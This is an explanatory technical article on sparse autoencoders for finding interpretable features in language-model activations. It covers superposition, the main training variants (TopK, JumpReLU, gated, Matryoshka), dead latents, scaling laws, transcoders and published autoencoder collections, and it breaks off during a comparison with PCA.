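# Sparse autoencoders as a way to find interpretable features in a neural network layer

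## Why researchers look for new directions in a layer's activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, network that is already trained. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The autoencoder rewrites the list of numbers that one layer produces as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one concept, even where the layer's neurons each respond to several. The method relies on a theory of how networks store information that grew out of this difficulty with single neurons.

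### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of d numbers, called an activation vector, for each token at every layer. The vector is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the d numbers. A vector's projection onto a direction of length one is how far the vector points along that direction. It equals the sum of the products of the two lists, multiplied entry by entry.

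Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks read from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. At any layer, the residual stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

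The MLP block contains another list of numbers, typically much longer. For an input vector h, the block computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands h, the function σ acts on each number in the expanded list separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is one entry of the expanded list after σ has been applied.

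A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. The obvious basis is the set of axes, one for each number in the list. Whether those axes mean anything depends on the architecture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper mostly from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one can apply an arbitrary invertible transformation to a network's word vectors and the inverse transformation to the weights that read them. The network behaves exactly as before even though every axis has changed, so the axes of that space have no special standing. The same is true of the residual stream. The MLP's hidden layer is different because σ treats each axis separately, so mixing the axes would change the computation. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It gives training a reason to line concepts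 up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that this will happen.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, called monosemantic neurons, respond to one concept. For example, researchers have found neurons in image classifiers that detect curves at one orientation. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no evident connection.

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in it that responds separately to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, rather than to some subtle shape that cats and cars share. To check this, researchers generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and these contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

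Language models contain similar cases. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models, but 2026 work on MLP neurons has called this into question.

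Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read an algorithm off a network's weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, which no one can consider individually.

### Concepts as directions

If a single neuron is the wrong unit, the natural next candidate is a direction across many neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Two features with directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂ contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the vector. (These W's are unrelated to the MLP's matrices.) Much of the idea's appeal came from a result with word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and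 adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

The network's architecture is another reason to look for directions. A neuron in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it needs only one step to pick out a feature that lies along a direction. Features stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract.

"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include "cat plus car" as well as "cat". Limiting the term to properties humans understand would exclude any that a network has learned but people don't yet understand. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. Claims to have found the true features of a real language model are hard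 to check because no one has a list of them.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, that this is true of some concepts. The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations can shift a model's behaviour in the expected way. Researchers have also documented representations that are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces, which is evidence against the strong version.

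Some of the counterexamples may be less damaging than they look. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, acknowledged that the paper's definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale the way vectors do. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. A feature that needs two or more dimensions, such as a continuous position within the week, can still add and scale this way, and most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. If features didn't add and scale this way, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret weights.

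### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis does not by itself explain the cat-and-car neuron, because the MLP encourages the network to align its concepts with individual neurons. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

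A d-dimensional space can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles only need to be close to right angles, the number it can hold grows exponentially with d. Features stored along such directions interfere with one another, because when one is active, the activation vector also projects slightly onto the directions of others, as though they were weakly active. Features interfere less when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are rarely active together.

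Three features in a plane show how this can work. Give them directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−½, √3/2)
- feature C: (−½, −√3/2)

If only A is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving a readout of 1, 0, 0, which matches the features' true strengths. The readout is also exact at any other positive strength and, by symmetry, when only B or C is active. Two numbers can therefore represent three features, provided only one is active at a time. The axes look polysemantic because the first coordinate changes whichever feature is active.

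Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces arrangements of this kind without anyone designing them. Their toy network compresses a vector of feature values into fewer dimensions, projects the result back onto each feature's direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. In one experiment, they gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

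InceptionV1, a network trained on a real task, has a neuron in one layer that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues read this as a sign that the mixing serves a purpose, since the network already had a pure car neuron before it mixed the car feature with others. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

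### Other routes to a polysemantic neuron

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not interfere. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

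Polysemanticity can also arise by accident during training. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who found it in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how it is measured. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the possibility that inputs which seem to express different concepts share a single word form. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank".

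Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. Superposition can occur in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They add that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not prove that superposition is present.

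### A dictionary is only loosely a change of basis

People often describe what a sparse autoencoder does as a change of basis, a term that fits a rotation of the axes well. A rotated basis still has d directions, each vector has exactly one set of coefficients in it, and the rotation can be reversed without losing information. If a network's features were merely rotated relative to its neurons, finding the right rotation would be enough to recover them.

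Under superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. The description needs a larger set of directions, called a dictionary. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Papers in this field often use the term "overcomplete basis", although in linear algebra a basis cannot be overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues approximate each activation vector as a fixed offset plus a sum of dictionary directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

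With an overcomplete dictionary, the coefficients are no longer unique. The three directions at 120 degrees add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the vector unchanged. For example, the point (1, 0) is one unit of A, but it is also 1½ units of A plus half a unit each of B and C, or minus one unit each of B and C. The vector alone doesn't determine which description to use, so researchers need another criterion. They usually use sparsity, which means choosing the description with the fewest nonzero coefficients, in this case A alone.

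Computing the vector from its coefficients is simple addition. Computing the coefficients from the vector means recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which is impossible in general unless we assume that most of the long list is zero. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as compressed sensing, and finding the sparsest answer exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case. Interpretability researchers also do not know the dictionary, so they have to learn it from the activations.

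### Three strategies, and why decomposition came to happen afterwards

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train a network that does not have it, decompose the activations of an ordinary network after training, or train a network with less superposition and then decompose its activations. Sparse autoencoders are usually used for the second. The method is then called "post hoc" because the network has already been trained and its weights do not change.

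Decomposing a network's activations after training cannot harm its performance, but Elhage and colleagues expected it to be hard. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The resulting directions are not parts of the network in the way neurons are, so a description based on them is less directly tied to how the network computes. The computation would also be enormous. For a large model, they imagined factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, using a dictionary perhaps a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

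Preventing superposition looked like a cleaner approach. In the toy networks, a penalty on hidden activity removed it but made the networks somewhat less accurate. Elhage and colleagues expected a large loss of accuracy in real language models, which seem to represent many things that rarely come up. Even so, an inaccurate network with readable neurons would have been valuable for research.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report that they tried to eliminate superposition by making activations sparser, to the point of training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, which is a more basic problem than lost accuracy.

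They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The neuron can only be on or off. The model's loss is cross-entropy, the standard training objective for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

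If the neuron fires only for A, it is on a quarter of the time, and the model then predicts the right token with certainty, so the loss is zero. The rest of the time, the model has to assign equal probability to the three remaining tokens, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the model has no superposition. This happens because an on/off signal is most informative when it splits the possibilities evenly, and a neuron reserved for one uncommon feature splits them very unevenly.

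The example is tiny, but the same incentive applies to the active neuron in the extreme case that Bricken and colleagues trained, where only one neuron is active at a time. They concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, which may have been too sweeping. Researchers have kept trying to train more readable networks, for instance by forcing most of the weights to zero, and Barez and colleagues say the lost accuracy can be recovered with scale. In 2023, though, the failure of architectural changes led Anthropic towards decomposing networks after training.

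The calculation also suggests why a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might mix features less than the layer's neurons do. The calculation depends on cross-entropy, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce the squared error between the original activation vector and its reconstruction. Mixing features does not necessarily help reduce that error.

Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder doesn't establish that the network itself is built from them. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They took no position, though they thought the similar directions found in different models suggested that features exist beyond any single model.

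## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents. Each latent has an activation, which changes with the input, and a direction, which is fixed once training ends. Many papers call latents "features", but that blurs the difference between a unit of the autoencoder and a variable that the original network represents. The autoencoder's width, or number of latents, is usually several times d, the number of dimensions in the layer, so its dictionary of directions is overcomplete.

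A sparse autoencoder is trained on activation vectors, without labels or a list of concepts to look for. The basic method has changed little since 2023. Most later work has focused on its rule for keeping the number of active latents small.

### Collecting the activations

The first step is to choose a place in the network, run a large amount of text through the network and record the activation vector at that place for each token. Bricken and colleagues used the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. They ran 40 million passages through it and took the vectors from 250 tokens in each, which gave them 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these so that every batch drew on many different texts. They trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of them, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each, and never used the same vector twice.

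Most later work uses activations from the residual stream. It has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used activations from the middle of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it specialised in predicting the next token.

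Researchers also rescale the vectors, because their size affects the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all vectors by the same constant, chosen to make their average squared length d. Gao and colleagues scaled each vector to length one, which also kept the unusually large vectors at the start of a text from dominating training.

### Encoding and decoding

For an activation vector x, the version used by Bricken and colleagues computes the latents' activations z and then a reconstruction x̂:

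z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector b_dec is the offset that every reconstruction starts from. Bricken and colleagues initialised it at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and let training adjust it. They also subtracted it from x before encoding, so that the encoder works on how x differs from a typical vector. Some later designs, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, skip the subtraction. In principle, their encoders can still compute the same function, because b_enc can make up for the missing term.

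Each latent has its own row in W_enc, bias in b_enc and column in W_dec. The row is the pattern the latent detects. The dot product of the row and the centred vector, plus the bias, is the latent's pre-activation, which ReLU turns into its activation. A more negative bias makes the latent harder to activate. The column is the latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds the result to the reconstruction.

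A very small example uses the three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section as both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns, with all biases set to zero. When only one feature is active, the encoder recovers its strength correctly, as before, and the decoder returns the vector exactly. When A and B are both active with strength 1, the pre-activations are ½, ½ and −1, so the decoder returns only half of the original vector. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this, but the decoder would then return twice the original vector when only one feature is active.

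The encoder makes mistakes of this kind because it estimates all the coefficients in one pass. Classical dictionary-learning methods instead search for the best coefficients separately for each vector, which is too slow for billions of vectors. Bricken and colleagues preferred the sparse autoencoder, though it is the weaker method, both for its speed and because they worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the network itself couldn't extract. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same form as an MLP block, so the network can plausibly extract whatever the autoencoder can.

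In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made W_enc the transpose of W_dec, so that each latent detects along the same direction that it writes. This halved the memory needed and left only one direction per latent to interpret, but they saw some loss of performance on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues kept the two matrices separate. They found three latents for different kinds of base64 (binary data written as text) that had similar decoder directions. The encoder rows of these latents differed more, which helped to distinguish the three kinds. A replication published with their paper found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's two directions, where 1 would mean they were the same. Separate matrices have since become standard.

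### The loss and the update

In the original method, the loss for one vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

where n is the width. The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, which are never negative. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder should give up for smaller activations. Its values aren't comparable between papers, because some average the squared error over the vector's entries and others add it up.

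Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, which is called L0 when averaged over tokens. This number is hard to train on directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers use the L1 penalty instead because it has a usable gradient and pushes weak activations all the way to zero.

Halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction cuts the penalty in half but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Training could repeat this indefinitely, lowering the penalty without making the activations any sparser. Keeping every decoder direction at length one prevents this. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so shrinking the activation and stretching the direction by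 the same factor leaves the penalty unchanged.

At each step, the training program computes the average loss over a batch, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The optimiser is usually Adam, which smooths these updates using running averages of past gradients. Bricken and colleagues reset the decoder directions to length one after each update. Before each update, they also removed the part of the gradient that would only change the directions' lengths, because Adam's averages would otherwise include movement that the reset undoes. This gave slightly better results.

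### Three measures of the result

L0 measures sparsity. For accuracy, the simplest measure is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation vector. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the autoencoder always outputs the mean. The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 0.65.

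A small error can still matter a great deal to the network, so researchers also replace the layer's activations with the reconstructions and let the network continue. "Loss recovered" compares the resulting next-token loss with two reference points:

1 − (loss with reconstructions − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting every activation in the layer to zero. If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 8.0 with zeros and 3.1 with reconstructions, the loss recovered is 1 − (3.1 − 3.0)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 98%.

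That figure makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because removing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the reconstructions inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute comparison is much more informative. Bricken and colleagues had a similar reservation about their own percentages, because a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similarly high ones.

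None of these numbers measures whether the latents are interpretable. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would, but ended up using several measures and reading examples by hand.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. To see why, suppose the centred vector lies exactly along one latent's direction at distance a, and only that latent is active. If its activation is z, the loss is

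(a − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ. Setting this to zero gives z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9. The loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 at z = 0.9 and 0.20 at z = 1, so training favors the smaller activation even though z = 1 would reconstruct a perfectly with the same single latent.

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so weak ones lose proportionally more. In this example, an input of strength 0.2 comes out at 0.1, and anything at or below 0.1 comes out as zero. The penalty is meant to remove small activations, but it also weakens large ones. A single number, λ, controls both effects, so tuning it can't change one without changing the other.

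Gao and colleagues readjusted the activations of trained autoencoders to improve the reconstruction. For autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the corrections were mostly upwards, as expected if the penalty shrinks activations, but they closed only part of the gap to a method without the penalty. The penalty therefore seems to affect which directions the autoencoder learns as well as how strongly it uses them.

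### Gated autoencoders

The encoder determines which latents are active and estimates how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate calculation for each task and applies the penalty only to the first. A latent's gate is open when W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate is positive, and its activation is then ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag). If the gate is closed, the activation is zero.

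To avoid nearly doubling the encoder's size, they gave a latent's two rows the same direction and let only their lengths and biases differ. Training needed another adjustment, because a yes-or-no gate passes no gradient back to its weights. The loss therefore has three parts:

- the usual squared error of the reconstruction
- an L1 penalty on the gate's positive pre-activations
- the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses those gate pre-activations as though they were the latents' activations

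The third part trains the gate to respond to what is in the vector. The decoder is frozen for this part so that it doesn't adapt to the gate's shrunken values.

On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for a comparable reconstruction. Each training step of a gated autoencoder took up to 50% more computation, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair, and the gated ones still performed better.

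### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder computes all the pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, so no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. Researchers can also choose L0 directly instead of training several autoencoders with different values of λ to see what L0 each gives.

The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents. Suppose k = 2 and a batch contains two tokens. The table shows their pre-activations for four latents whose directions are at right angles. In this example, the pre-activations are also the correct strengths.

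| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

TopK keeps 2.0 and 0.1 for token 1, although the second latent adds little to the reconstruction. For token 2 it keeps 1.2 and 0.9 and discards 0.8. Because the directions are at right angles, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values, which for token 2 is 0.8² = 0.64.

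*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit to the whole batch. With two tokens and k = 2, it keeps the four largest values in the table: 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8. It discards only 0.1, so the squared error falls to 0.01 with the same average number of active latents. In an autoencoder trained this way on GPT-2 Small, some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens that used very few latents were the marker that opens a text, whose activations contain little information.

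Because BatchTopK ranks activations across a whole batch, the features kept for a token depend on which other tokens are in the batch. To avoid this dependence in use, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training. Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK during training and a threshold afterwards.

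### JumpReLU

A sparse autoencoder can also learn a separate threshold for each latent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs zero below the threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1 when its feature is present, but interference sometimes raises it to 0.3 when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false positive but also reduces the correct activation to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the false positive and keeps the 1. A gated autoencoder with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to one with JumpReLU, although its training is more complicated.

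Rajamanoharan and colleagues also penalised L0 itself, adding λ to the loss for each active latent, however large its activation. In the earlier one-latent example, the best z is now either a, which gives a loss of λ, or 0, which gives a loss of a². The latent should therefore be active, at full strength, only when a is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.2, the cut-off is about 0.45, and an input of strength 1 is reconstructed as 1.

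This brings back the problem that a count has no useful gradient. For almost any single vector, moving the threshold slightly changes nothing. Over a large collection of vectors, though, it switches the latent on or off for the vectors whose pre-activations lie close to the threshold, so the average loss does have a slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated this slope from vectors that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The other weights are trained only on the reconstruction error.

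No method is best in every comparison. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated autoencoders and at least as well as TopK. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error, but JumpReLU usually degraded the model's predictions less. JumpReLU and TopK also produce a few latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

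In practice, the methods differ mostly in how they are tuned. TopK and BatchTopK let a researcher set L0 directly, whereas JumpReLU requires a search over λ to reach a given L0. Another method, bias adaptation, adjusts the encoder's biases during training. It is more important for what researchers have proved about it than for its use in practice.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

All these methods assume that the sparsest accurate description is the best one. This can fail when one concept includes another. For example, an accurate description of a comma might activate both a "punctuation" latent and a "comma" latent. An autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by adding the punctuation direction to the comma latent. With enough latents, it can do the same for full stops and question marks, until the punctuation latent disappears or stops responding to some punctuation marks.

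To help general latents keep responding to cases that specialised latents also cover, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nested several dictionaries inside one another in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. For example, the first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the vector on their own, then the first 4,000, and then all 16,000. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at each size. Because the first group must reconstruct the vector without a specialised comma latent that comes later in the list, training encourages it to keep a general punctuation latent that also responds to commas.

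Matryoshka training changes what the latents have to reconstruct but doesn't specify how the autoencoder limits the number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK for Gemma 2 2B. General latents had fewer gaps, but reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting still doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same latents.

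### Dead latents

During training, some latents stop activating on any input. Such a latent normally receives no gradient, so it cannot recover. Researchers often call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens.

The share of dead latents can grow quickly with width. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65%, respectively, were dead at the end of training. The largest had only about 12 million working latents.

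Bricken and colleagues repeatedly restarted dead latents at points where the autoencoder was doing badly. Their procedure had six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not been active in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on a random sample of 819,200 activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
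4. For each dead latent, draw a vector with these probabilities, scale it to length one and use it as the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder row the same way, with only a fifth of the average length among working latents, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for the weights that have changed.

Because its encoder row is short, the new latent responds weakly at first and disturbs the others less. The loss still jumped after each restart, and restarting too often made training fail.

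Gao and colleagues used a gentler method that runs throughout training. They took the error left by the working latents, x − x̂, and reconstructed it from the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations. They then added the squared error of this reconstruction to the loss, multiplied by 1/32. This gives dead latents a gradient that trains them to represent what the autoencoder is missing, and it adds about 10% to the computation. They also started each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of latents died in their experiments. With both, only 7% were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.

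Latents can be wasted even if they are not counted as dead. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were active about once in 10 million tokens. Almost none of these latents were interpretable, and the researchers concluded that the cluster was an artefact of training.

### Choosing width, L0 and the amount of data

There is no known correct width, since no one knows how many features a layer contains. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 latents, equal to the number of neurons, to 131,072. Barez and colleagues report that widths of four to eight times d are standard for the middle layers of a model, and that k is commonly between 32 and 150. Tests with known features have shown that a wrong L0 can damage the latents.

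If k is close to d, the autoencoder can use many latents that are active most of the time and reconstruct the vector without finding anything sparse. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, Gao and colleagues saw this begin at around k = 256 and become pronounced at k = 512. An autoencoder with an unlimited number of latents could use a separate one for every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with k = 1, but its dictionary would only be a list of the data.

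Between these extremes, the error falls predictably. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to the error of TopK autoencoders with n latents, measured as a share of the variance:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At k = 32, the first part is proportional to n^−0.16, so doubling the width reduces it by about 11%. The second part is about 0.20 and doesn't depend on n. Taken literally, the formula implies that extra width could never raise the explained variance above about 0.80 at that sparsity. The formula can't hold at every width, given the perfect but useless dictionary just described, but it suggests that increasing width alone is an inefficient way to remove the remaining error. Gao and colleagues thought that some of this error might be unstructured noise in the activations.

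Wider autoencoders also need more data. The number of tokens needed before the error stopped falling grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the autoencoder's width. At the GPT-4 rate, an autoencoder ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the width multiplied by the number of tokens, so it rises about 45-fold. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent autoencoder on 40 billion tokens but didn't have enough compute to continue until the error levelled off.

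With a fixed compute budget, it is better to train a wider dictionary for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues measured how best to divide the budget between width and training steps, and found that the ideal width grew somewhat faster with the budget than the ideal number of steps. However, they optimised the training loss, which they considered only a rough guide to whether the latents were useful. Gao and colleagues raised a related objection to comparing errors across widths: a wider dictionary has more patterns to choose from, so it can reach a lower error without having better latents.

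### Variants with a different target

The methods so far all reconstruct the activation vector they receive. They describe what a layer contains at one point, but not how the network computed it or uses it next.

An autoencoder trained end to end still describes a single layer, but it is trained to preserve the network's final output probabilities instead of minimising the squared error at that layer. Gao and colleagues credit the idea to Braun and colleagues (2024). End-to-end training favours small patterns that affect the output, which an ordinary autoencoder might miss because it uses its latents for large patterns that hardly affect it.

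A transcoder uses a sparse set of latents to predict an MLP block's output vector from its input vector. Barez and colleagues consider transcoders more suitable than sparse autoencoders for MLP blocks, because the latents represent steps in the block's calculation. Each latent in an ordinary transcoder belongs to one block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a feature needs only one latent even if several layers use it.

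A full set of cross-layer transcoders for a model with L layers needs a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer, L(L + 1)/2 in all. With 40 layers, the set has nearly 11 times as many weights as one ordinary transcoder per layer. Training a set for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours of computation on H100 processors. Cross-layer transcoders also imitate the MLP blocks imperfectly. When they replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

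A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. Each latent has a single activation that all the layers share and a separate direction for each layer, so a researcher can follow a feature as it persists or changes through the network. Researchers also compare two models by training one crosscoder on the activations of both. Like an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder describes activations and doesn't replace the calculation that produced them.

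### Open collections

Many research groups cannot train autoencoders at these scales, and much of the work therefore relies on published ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection has JumpReLU autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, along with models that span several layers. In its announcement, Google DeepMind calls it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory and says that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

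Other large collections include Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse latents and the text that activates them. In 2026 it also hosted autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

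## How sparse autoencoders compared with other ways of choosing directions

A sparse autoencoder is one of many ways to choose directions in a layer's activation space, and most of the others are older and need less computation. Researchers settled on it from about 2023, after its latents received better interpretability ratings than several rivals in small language models and it proved practical on very large ones. They based that choice on fewer and smaller head-to-head comparisons than you would expect from the method's later popularity.

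### The rivals and what they assume

The simplest option is to use the layer's own coordinates. This assumes that the individual axes are meaningful, which is reasonable for MLP neurons but hard to justify for the residual stream. Choosing directions at random requires no such assumption. Researchers include random directions as a control, because a method that does no better than them gives no evidence that it has found interpretable features.

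Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. It assumes that important directions are perpendicular and carry a lot of variance.

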